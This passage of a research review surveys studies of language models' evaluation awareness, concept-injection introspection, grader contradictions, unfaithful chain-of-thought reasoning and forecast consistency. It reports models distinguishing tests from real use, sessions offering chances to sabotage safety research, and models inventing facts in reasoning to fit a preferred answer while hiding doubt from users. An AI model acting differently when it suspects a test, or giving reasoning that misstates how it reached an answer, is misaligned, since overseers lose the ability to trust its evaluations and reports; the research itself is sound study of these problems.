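The revision changed the wording and randomised the terms at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Each prompt appeared with the terms in only one order, so we can't calculate a contradiction rate from the results. The new question is also now about the prompt rather than the model's own situation. A high score shows that a model can sort prompts into two kinds, but not that it would conclude that it was itself being tested. All these models are old, so we can learn little about current ones from the results.

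Another version of the task did not use yes/no answers. It told the model, for example, to reply in English if the prompt came from real use and in German if it came from an evaluation. In the control condition, a coin flip decided the language. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat their control scores both on this task and on one that required a fixed phrase, although Claude 3 Sonnet had failed the rephrased question. GPT-4o had passed that question but beat its control score on neither task. Answering a question about tests and acting on the difference between tests and real use are therefore separate abilities, at least in these models.

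Asking directly can also make models too ready to suspect a test. Researchers gave five models 976 prompts, half from benchmarks and half from real use, and asked whether each was an evaluation. Four of the models said yes for most prompts of both kinds. An open-ended question about what the user really wanted produced fewer false alarms, but overall accuracy was about the same.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute showed Claude models two transcripts of coding sessions and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. They chose at random among eight prompts and randomised the order of the transcripts. Randomising prevents one odd wording or a preference for one position from deciding the result, but it averages these biases out instead of measuring them.

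They also loaded single sessions into a model's context and asked whether the session had been an evaluation. Unlike a choice between two transcripts, this question does not cancel out a model's general tendency to answer "evaluation", so the test is whether the model gives that answer more often after simulated sessions than after real ones.

To test how realistic their simulated sessions were, Souly and colleagues ran tasks from the institute's own use of a coding assistant through the simulator. The models could hardly tell the real and simulated sessions apart. When comparing two transcripts, most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, scored 62%. The models did considerably better when the simulated sessions included opportunities to sabotage safety research, and they often explained that the situation was sensitive and the stakes were high.

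This is the same problem as with writing quality. A model that assumed every high-stakes task was a test would do well on those comparisons under all eight prompts, but would be wrong when given a real high-stakes task.

### Adding a concept to a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as activations. Researchers can change these numbers while the model runs and then ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. To inject the concept "bread", for example, the procedure is:

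1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations just before it replies.

2. Subtract the average activations for 100 other words, which leaves a pattern specific to bread.

3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials.

4. Ask "Do you detect an injected thought?" and what the thought is about, while adding the pattern to the activations at one layer. A multiplier sets the strength.

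Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model first said it had noticed something and then named the concept. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one.

The lack of false alarms rules out a constant tendency to say "yes". But injecting a concept, which adds numbers to the model's activations, might make "yes" more likely whatever the question, and trials without an injection can't reveal that. Lindsey therefore injected the same concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say "yes" any more often than usual.

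A model injected with the concept of bread might claim to detect a thought only because the claim gives it a reason to talk about bread. To test this, in another variant, Lindsey invited the model to discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections. In a further variant, Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept, so counting "yes" answers alone would have greatly overstated the effect.

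### A general shift toward "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Detecting the Disturbance* with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the injection did push answers toward "yes". They measured logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, instead of counting answers. Without an injection, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher than the logit for "YES" on the detection question. A strong injection at the first layer moved the balance toward "YES" by 3.19. After correcting for the model's usual preference for "NO", its detection accuracy appeared to be 97%. But the same injection moved the balance by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical (correlation 0.999), so the yes/no answers gave no evidence that the model detected the injection.

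Hahami and colleagues then used questions that a model couldn't answer correctly just by tending to say "yes". The model identified which of ten sentences had received an injection up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both results held only for injections in the early layers.

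These results, too, may have a simpler explanation. An injection might make a sentence stand out, so that the model names it in reply to almost any question about the sentences. Asking which sentence had the weaker injection would test this, because a model that just names whatever stands out would again pick the sentence with the stronger injection.

The blog post *Introspection or confusion?* argues that injections confuse small models. If a model is very sure that the answer is "no", almost any disturbance will make it less sure, and a large enough one will sometimes produce a "yes". In a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters, and in smaller Qwen and Llama models, injections shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" in much the same way for the question about detecting an injection as for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

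The post also explains why counting answers can mislead. Suppose "no" is ahead by 4 on the detection question and by 8 on the arithmetic question, and an injection shifts both by 5 toward "yes". The first answer changes to "yes" and the second stays "no", so the model seems to have detected something even though the injection affected both questions equally. Lindsey's control counted answers, so it could have missed a shift too small to change the answers to easy questions. The objection is weaker for larger models, which the post didn't test. One commenter who tried two Gemma models found that the answers to the two questions shifted together for some concepts and separately for others.

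### Asking after the injection has ended

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed an exchange, then stopped the injection before asking the model whether they had injected anything. The model could answer correctly only by using traces left in its stored representation of that exchange. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such traces, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

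The control questions included some whose answer is always "no" and some whose answer is always "yes", and the probabilities for both moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large change in odds barely moves a probability that starts close to zero. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies its odds by about 82. If a control question started at 0.001%, the same multiplication would raise it only to about 0.08%.

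Ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test because the model's probability of answering "yes" started near 50%. The same push should have raised it to about 99%, but it moved by at most 8 points. This is strong evidence against a general pull toward "yes", but it doesn't rule out confusion, since a confused model would also answer "yes" about half the time.

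A fourth group of questions makes it harder to rule out confusion as the explanation. These questions have a definite answer that the model often gets wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?" The injection shifted the answers to these questions by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions by more than it shifted the answers to the questions about injection. The results also varied greatly with the prompt and the model. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

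A model can also answer "no" when some of its layers contain a signal for "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues estimated, for each layer, what the model would answer if that layer were its last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% in some of the later layers, then dropped sharply in the final two or three. A test based only on the model's replies could therefore underestimate what the model detects.

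The Qwen model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. It almost always identified programming, but never cats or bread. A bias toward answering "yes" can't explain this, but injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, even if the model has detected nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) raise this objection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, and argue that models can sometimes detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. In their tests of a larger Qwen model, three quarters of the wrong guesses were "apple". When they stopped the injection before the model replied, it claimed detection about as often as before. For injections in the middle or later layers, however, it mentioned the right concept much less often.

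### Control questions closer to the original

Lederman and Mahowald also used control questions much closer to the original question. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none, and on unrelated questions like Lindsey's, they rarely switched to "yes".

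The results were different when the control questions kept the framing of the experiment. In one, the model read a conversation between a researcher and another model, and had to say whether the researcher had injected a thought into that other model. It had no evidence either way, so any increase in "yes" answers had to come from the injection into its own activations. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. This suggests a bias toward "yes" that appears only with prompts of this kind, so unrelated control questions don't detect it.

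At other layers, the models said "yes" about themselves much more often. At some of these layers, Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen about impossible or absurd events. They told it that on half the trials they would give it the feeling of having hands. Under one setting, it claimed to have that feeling 29% of the time and said 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates are high for such questions, but they stayed below the rate at which it claimed to detect an injected thought.

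The researchers first took Qwen's tendency to say "yes" more often about itself than about another model as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. They later lost confidence in this because the question about the other model came with a much longer prompt. When they asked about Qwen itself in an equally long prompt, it also said "yes" much less often in the early layers. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, "yes" became much more common, though often still significantly less common than when they asked about Qwen. Some first-person effect therefore remains, but it is smaller than it first seemed and depends on the prompt.

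### Control questions are not inverted questions

A question about breathing underwater has the same correct answer whether or not there has been an injection. A true inversion, such as "Is your processing unaltered?", has a correct answer that changes from "yes" to "no" when the injection starts. The two test for different things, as these simplified cases show:

| What the injection does | "Do you detect an injected thought?" | "Can humans breathe underwater?" | "Is your processing unaltered?" |
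|---|---|---|---|
| The model detects it | yes | no | no |
| It pulls every answer toward "yes" | yes | yes | yes |
| It pulls answers toward "yes" only when the question is about the model's state | yes | no | yes |
| It confuses the model completely | "yes" half the time | "yes" half the time | "yes" half the time |

The inverted question, unlike the unrelated one, can distinguish a model that detects the injection from one that says "yes" to any question about its own state. None of the studies discussed here used an inverted question, including Lederman and Mahowald's, even though their results suggest that a pull limited to certain prompts is a real possibility.

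The paired questions would need to be exact opposites. "Do you detect an injected thought?" and "Is your processing unaltered?" are not, because "no" is the right answer to both if the injection changed the model's processing without the model detecting it. A researcher could instead ask "Is this an injection trial?" in one conversation and "Is this a control trial?" in another, since the model already knows that every trial is one or the other.

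An inverted pair still couldn't replace the questions about another model. An injection might make a model more inclined to conclude that someone has tampered with a model, whether itself or another. It would then answer both questions about its own trial correctly and consistently, and only its answer to a question about another model would show that the conclusion wasn't specifically about itself.

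## Contradictory verdicts backed by written reasoning: graders and factual comparisons

Model graders often write a reason before giving a verdict. This might remove contradictions, because a grader that first works out what a chatbot's reply contains should reach the same conclusion under either wording of the question. Or the grader might still contradict itself and give a reason for each verdict.

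In an example from Hwang and colleagues, GPT-5 gave contradictory verdicts on a chatbot's reply, each with a reason that sounds sensible on its own. A user had asked the chatbot for a plan to steal from a charity. When asked whether the reply gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 answered "no", because the reply only vaguely described things like setting up a fake charity. When asked whether the reply avoided concrete guidance, it also answered "no", because setting up a fake charity and asking for donations on social media is a specific tactic.

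### Fourteen graders and four tasks

The 14 graders in that study judged whether 1,000 answers were truthful, whether 300 chatbot replies gave real help with a prohibited request (jailbreak detection), whether 1,000 texts were toxic, and whether 1,000 sentences were grammatical. They judged every item under a positive and a negative wording. The prompts told them to think step by step, write a one-sentence reason and then answer yes or no. The researchers scored only the answer, and set the temperature to 0 for models that allow it. They calculated three measures:

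- **Inconsistency** is the contradiction rate.
- **Acquiescence bias** is the share of "yes" answers across both wordings, minus 50%.
- **Task-induced bias** is how far the share of "yes" answers on one task lies above or below a grader's overall share, averaged over the graders.

These are the results for nine of the graders:

| Grader | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average inconsistency | Acquiescence bias (points) |
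|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| o4-mini | 8.6% | 11.7% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 7.6% | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
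| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% | −0.8 |

GPT-5-mini was the most consistent on average and Llama 3.2 1B the least. Larger models were mostly more consistent, but a model with a good average may not be consistent on every task. Qwen 2.5 14B was among the most consistent models at grading grammar but was the least consistent at grading toxicity.

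These results show that a one-sentence reason isn't enough to prevent contradictions, but not how many there would have been without one, because every grader wrote a reason. The longer reasoning of o4-mini doesn't seem to have helped much either, since its average was almost the same as that of GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage.

Random variation explains little of this, at least for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers gave it each prompt three times, its verdicts disagreed on only 0.8% of items. They didn't run a similar check with paraphrases, so some of the remaining contradictions could come from rewording in general rather than from the reversal.

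The acquiescence score is easy to misread because yes/yes and no/no contradictions cancel out. Llama 3.2 1B had the most contradictions but scored almost zero because the two kinds were about equally common. It may have missed the negation, or favored "yes" on some tasks and "no" on others. Judging from the two scores together, about four in five of Qwen 2.5 3B's contradictions were no/no, which fits the researchers' description of a model that defaults to "no". GPT-5 had a similar proportion but far fewer contradictions.

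All four Llama models leaned toward "yes" and all four OpenAI models toward "no". Hwang and colleagues see this as a trait of each model family, but every lean was under 3 points except those of two Qwen models. Answers also varied by task, with more "yes" answers to questions about grammar and toxicity and more "no" answers to questions about truthfulness and jailbreaks.

Jailbreak detection produced the most contradictions, averaging about 25% across the graders. This may be partly due to how the questions were written. If a reply contains a little concrete guidance, but too little to be useful, a grader could reasonably answer "no" both to whether it provides "guidance that would enable the prohibited goal" and to whether it avoids guidance.

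### What this does to a pass rate

GPT-5 gave contradictory verdicts on 32 of the 300 jailbreak items (10.67%). If the two questions are true opposites, at least 32 of its 600 verdicts were wrong. The contradictions can also change the pass rate a company reports.

Suppose that 200 of the 300 replies pass under both wordings and 68 fail under both. The other 32 are contradictory, and the pass rate depends on how they split:

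| The 32 contradictory replies | Pass rate with "Did it provide guidance?" | Pass rate with "Did it avoid guidance?" |
|---|---|---|
| All no/no | 77% | 67% |
| Half no/no, half yes/yes | 72% | 72% |
| All yes/yes | 67% | 77% |

In the first and last rows, changing the wording moves the pass rate by almost 11 points, about twice the margin of error from testing only 300 replies. In the middle row, the two pass rates match, but 16 replies pass under one wording and fail under the other. This would matter to a company that blocks individual replies or trains a chatbot on the verdicts, though not much to someone who only wants the overall rate.

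Using one wording for every chatbot makes comparisons fairer, but the grader's lean will still affect one chatbot's score more than another's if it gives more borderline replies.

A grader's written reasons don't reliably show what drove its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), graders chose between two responses with labels such as "expert" or "unknown" attached. Swapping those two labels changed how often graders picked the first response by up to 18 percentage points, but their written reasons almost never mentioned such labels.

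### Choosing the correct answers, then the incorrect ones

Graders also have to choose among several candidate answers. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) gave six models mathematical questions with four or five candidate answers each. They asked each model for "the correct ones" and, separately, for "the incorrect ones".

One question asked for the largest integer *n* for which 101 × *n*² is at most 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 correctly chose 9. When asked for the incorrect answers, it listed 9, 10 and 11, which contradicted its first answer and omitted 7 and 8.

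To score such answers, Ahn and Yin compare the options that a model calls correct with the options that it doesn't call incorrect. They measure the overlap with F1, which is twice the number of shared options divided by the combined size of the two sets. The inconsistency score is 1 − F1, written here as a percentage. If a model first chooses 9, its score depends on the second list as follows:

| Options it lists as incorrect | Options left over | Inconsistency score |
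|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 10, 11 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 8, 10 | 9, 11 | 33% |
| 10, 11 | 7, 8, 9 | 50% |
| 11 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 60% |
| 9, 10, 11 | 7, 8 | 100% |

GPT-4 had the lowest average score, 39.98%, and Llama 3 8B had the highest, 79.55%. These aren't contradiction rates, because the model calls the same option both correct and incorrect only in the last row. A model that always chose one of five options as correct and a single different option as incorrect would score 60%, about the same as Qwen 2.5 72B's average, without ever contradicting itself. The score also treats two empty replies as completely inconsistent, and Ahn and Yin found that the open models often stopped without giving a valid answer.

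Incomplete lists are still mistakes, because the prompt asked for all the incorrect options. Running the prompts again changed the scores very little, and replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with synonyms usually changed them by less than 5 points. Models with higher scores tended to make more errors on a separate test of negation (correlation 0.67), but this is weak evidence that negation is the cause, because it comes from only six models.

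Showing GPT-4 the worked solution behind each candidate reduced its inconsistency on one set of problems, as did adding a sentence explaining that the incorrect options are the ones that differ from the correct ones. Reasoning can therefore help a grader when it contains information about the candidates that the grader would otherwise lack.

Using the two prompts together can also improve accuracy. When Ahn and Yin kept only answers that were consistent across both prompts, GPT-4's accuracy on one test rose to 82.0%, compared with 79.5% for a majority vote over repeated attempts. The method made little difference for Llama 3 8B, which handled the reversed prompt badly.

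### Two books with changing page counts

A book's length is much less a matter of judgement than whether guidance is harmful. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "yes" both when asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves* and when asked the reverse. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages both times, but it usually put *The Great Hunt* at more than 800 pages for the first question and at about 600 for the second.

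This example comes from Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Earlier researchers had mostly tested this by planting hints in prompts or editing the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues asked ordinary factual questions instead, which they built in five steps:

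1. They took facts about films, books, songs, people, news articles and places. They kept fairly obscure items, to make the questions hard, and removed names that could refer to more than one thing.

2. They looked up each value online and kept only items with at least two sources.

3. They paired items whose values differed by 5% to 25% of the full range, with extra minimums such as two years between release dates. This excluded ties.

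4. They had ChatGPT-4o remove ambiguous questions, then check each remaining question against its reverse to confirm that the answers had to be opposite. Over five rounds, three of the researchers inspected samples and revised this filter.

5. They sampled up to 100 pairs for each combination of topic and comparison, such as "books, longer than". This produced 4,834 pairs.

Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, reasoning step by step before each answer. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, so at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same word. The model also had to lean toward that word by at least 5 points across all questions of the same kind.

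This is much stricter than counting contradictions. A model that said "yes" six times out of ten to both questions would contradict itself about half the time, but the pair wouldn't count. The aim was to find systematic bias, and the resulting rates are a poor measure of how often two single answers would disagree.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
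| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

These rates come from the latest version of the study, published in 2026, though the models date from 2024 and 2025. Earlier versions reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%. The rates fell as the researchers removed more ambiguous questions, so part of the original effect came from pairs that weren't truly opposite.

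One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter, without seeing its verdicts, and judged 2% of them ambiguous. That is higher than the rate of unfaithful pairs for many of the models, so ambiguity could in principle explain most of the pairs counted as unfaithful for those models. In one pair counted against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model said that each of two cities was smaller than the other, but published figures for the area of one of them, Mérida, range from about 27 to 59 square kilometres.

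Ambiguity can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%, and it doesn't explain why a model would choose whichever reading of "Mérida" lets it answer "yes". Arcuschin and colleagues also ran a test that compared latitudes only for places with nearly the same longitude, and vice versa, so that "south of" or "east of" had a clearer meaning. GPT-4o-mini still had 9.06% unfaithful pairs, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none.

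Having to choose between two bad options does not fully explain these results. Allowing the models to answer "N/A" reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate from 7.42% to 4.76%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly.

### Better reasoning or fewer answers?

Extended reasoning almost eliminated the unfaithful pairs in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had fewer than its ordinary model V3. But Claude improved partly because it declined to answer some questions. With up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, it gave at least one response without a clear yes or no to 27.1% of the questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the number of unfaithful pairs rose from 2 to about 12. The researchers found that the longer reasoning sometimes contained made-up grounds for an answer where the shorter reasoning had stated that information was lacking.

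For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself about the release dates of two Indian films when it used extended reasoning. Without extended reasoning, it said it didn't know when *Puratchikkaaran* came out. With it, the model said in all 25 attempts that *Taal*, a film from 1999, came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 attempts that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later. It dated *Puratchikkaaran* before or after 1999 to fit the answer, for example to 1990 or 2013. The model expressed doubt about the dates in 32% of its reasoning texts, but never in the final answers that a user would read.

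*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning is more likely on questions where a model's beliefs are weak. Arcuschin and colleagues deliberately chose obscure items, such as these films, so the rates they report probably overstate the problem for well-known facts.

### What the contradictions show about the reasoning

When a model gives a book 800 pages in one conversation and 600 in another, something other than a settled belief about the book's length affects its answer. One main explanation is that the model leans toward "yes" before it starts reasoning, then produces a page count to fit. The other is that the order of the titles affects which page count it recalls, and it bases its answer on that number. In the second case, "800 is more than 700, so yes" would be an accurate account of how the model got its answer, even though the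 page count was unreliable.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled this, but they think the first explanation is more likely. Some contradictions involve no change of facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often said "no" again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the median share of those pairs in which the model switched its argument but kept the same facts was 18%. The median share in which only the facts changed was 52%, so unreliable recall is still a plausible explanation for about half of the pairs.

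The researchers also looked for a lean in Llama 3.3 70B's activations before it began to reason. A simple statistical model of these activations predicted about two thirds of the variation in how strongly Llama leaned toward "yes" on different kinds of question, including topics left out when they fitted the model. This suggests the lean is partly in place before the reasoning begins. But many of the topics were similar, such as the latitudes of American cities and of American counties, which made the left-out ones easier to predict. The result also concerns the average lean for a kind of question and doesn't show that the lean causes any particular answer.

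Asking about "shorter" as well as "longer" could help separate the explanations:

| | "Is A longer than B?" | "Is B longer than A?" | "Is A shorter than B?" | "Is B shorter than A?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model favors "yes" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The model recalls the first book as longer | yes | yes | no | no |

The dataset contains all four forms. The researchers plotted the leans of two models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini. The lean usually depended on the comparison as well as the topic, although some topics had a similar lean for both comparisons. A general preference for "yes" or "no" is therefore not the whole explanation.

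Reasoning is post-hoc if a model writes it after effectively settling on an answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for this by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer. If the answer matches the one the model gives after its full reasoning, the steps that were cut probably didn't determine it. The paper also points out that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, since a model may accurately report why it had already reached its conclusion.

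A model can pass the reversed-question test without reasoning faithfully, since it could ignore its own written steps and still answer every pair consistently. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for spotting answers to distrust than for certifying answers as correct. An obvious error in the reasoning is grounds to discount the answer, but sound-looking reasoning doesn't confirm it, because the model may give an equally sound-looking argument for the contradictory answer in another conversation.

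### Contradictions between related inferences

Two answers can also conflict when neither question is the reverse of the other. "If it is raining, the ground is wet" has the contrapositive "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The statements are logically equivalent, so a model that accepts one and rejects the other contradicts itself.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four variations of each, including contrapositives, double negations and reversed questions. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original and the reversed question correctly 94.6% of the time, but both the original and its contrapositive only 72.4% of the time. A test that used only reversed questions would have missed most of the model's failures.

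They also ran two models with reasoning turned off and at a high setting. A group of five questions counted as consistent only if the model got all five right:

| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, all questions | 60.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, all questions | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, nested negations | 50% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, questions about "all" and "some" | 92% | 20% |

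Extended reasoning clearly helped with negation, but telling the models to think step by step with the reasoning setting off had almost no effect. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose by 1.4 points and GPT-5.4's stayed the same.

GPT-5.4 scored poorly on "all" and "some" because it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions. The researchers marked all of these answers wrong and attribute them to excessive caution. Some may be defensible if the questions involve inferring "some" from "all". In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" doesn't imply that some unicorns are white, because there may be no unicorns. The score requires correct answers, so it also penalises a model that consistently answers "cannot be determined".

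*Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, introduces *ConsistencyBench*, a benchmark of 493 sets of related questions. Some sets test contrapositives, and others test chains of inference, where a model might accept every step but reject the conclusion. GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the 18 models tested, answered 83.0% of the individual questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets.

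Much of this gap is expected given the size of the sets. They average about four questions, so a model that was right 83% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get every answer right in roughly 49% of sets. The low score is still informative because if GPT-4.1 had a coherent but partly mistaken view of each situation, its errors would cluster in fewer sets and it would get more sets entirely right.

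Software can repair some of these contradictions after the model has answered. The same paper describes a method that detects and revises conflicting answers, which raised consistency by 6.6 points on average across 17 models, and accuracy by 2.8 points. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* reports a larger improvement, from 0.56 to 0.94 on its consistency score, using a logic program that checks whether the model's claims can all be true together. Such a program can make the claims compatible without determining which are true.

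### Changing the instructions between questions

The tests above kept the instructions nearly the same for both questions in a pair. But a company may use one model in several products, each with its own system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message). *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* (Subramaniam) tested four models on 120 pairs of related questions under six configurations, which varied the system prompt or the request for step-by-step reasoning. Contradictions were about twice as common when the two questions were asked under different configurations as when they were asked under the same one. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of wording should therefore keep the configuration fixed, but the result may underestimate how often the model contradicts itself when its instructions vary.

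Step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictions on deductive questions, whose answers follow strictly from the premises, but increased them on abductive questions, which ask for the best explanation of the evidence. The increase occurred even when both questions used the same configuration.

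## Forecasts: checking answers before the truth is known

A forecaster that gives a 7% chance that Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028 must give a 93% chance that it won't. If the forecaster gives 80% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and we can tell this without waiting until 2028.

A pair of forecasts can reveal an error that a single outcome can't. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been right, because such events fail to happen 30% of the time. Judging forecasts by their outcomes therefore requires many forecasts. But if the probabilities given for an event and its opposite add up to 120%, the two forecasts must be off by at least 10 percentage points on average.

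### The first tests, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Fluri and colleagues tested their consistency checks on chess, legal decisions and forecasts. Even the superhuman chess engine Leela Chess Zero sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69% when they rotated or mirrored the board in ways that made no difference to the game. Such large changes were rare, but a search designed to find failures found up to nine times more of them than random sampling. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5 denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

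They used four tests for forecasts, mostly about events in 2025 or later. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording the question doesn't change the probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
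| Monotonicity | A quantity that can only rise (or only fall) does so in the forecasts for later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For negation, a strong violation means that the sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by more than 20 points. The rows aren't directly comparable, because each test has its own formula. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of only 0.04 is enough for a strong violation. This partly explains the high rates. Randomness wasn't the main cause of the violations. When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as with paraphrases.

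They also told the models to write the opposite question first and then answer both together. This reduced GPT-4's strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, and GPT-3.5's from 52.6% to 37.1%. But GPT-4's rates on the other two tests they repeated went up, from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Each increase amounts to about five questions, so both may be due to chance. Still, there was no sign that reducing one kind of inconsistency reduces the others.

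### Putting a price on a contradiction

Contradictions between probabilities can be large or small, so researchers need a way to measure them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure based on betting, which treats each forecast as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. A trader who sells one contract on each collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens.

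A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit, and an arbitrageur is a trader who looks for one. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent (they could all come from a single probability distribution) exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using this theorem to test language models without labels. It recommends giving the model the same role, such as weather forecaster, for every question in a test, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles have to be coherent with each other.

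If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat the bet forever, and even a tiny inconsistency would be worth an infinite amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market maker who adjusts the prices as the trader buys and sells. A trader who moves a price from *a* to *b* earns log *b* − log *a* if the event happens, and log(1 − *b*) − log(1 − *a*) if it doesn't. To exploit an inconsistent pair, the trader moves the two prices to *r* and 1 − *r*, choosing *r* so that the total profit is the same either way. That profit is the inconsistency score:

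V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Here p is the forecast for the event, q is the forecast for its opposite, and log is the natural logarithm. If the forecasts are consistent, q is 1 − p, the two square roots are p and 1 − p, and V is −2 log 1, which is zero. Here are two inconsistent pairs:

| | p = 0.5, q = 0.6 | p = 0.89, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| p + q | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Distance from one | 0.10 | 0.10 |
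| √(p(1 − q)) | 0.447 | 0.939 |
| √((1 − p)q) | 0.548 | 0.033 |
| V | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Consistent forecast for the event, *r* | 0.45 | 0.97 |

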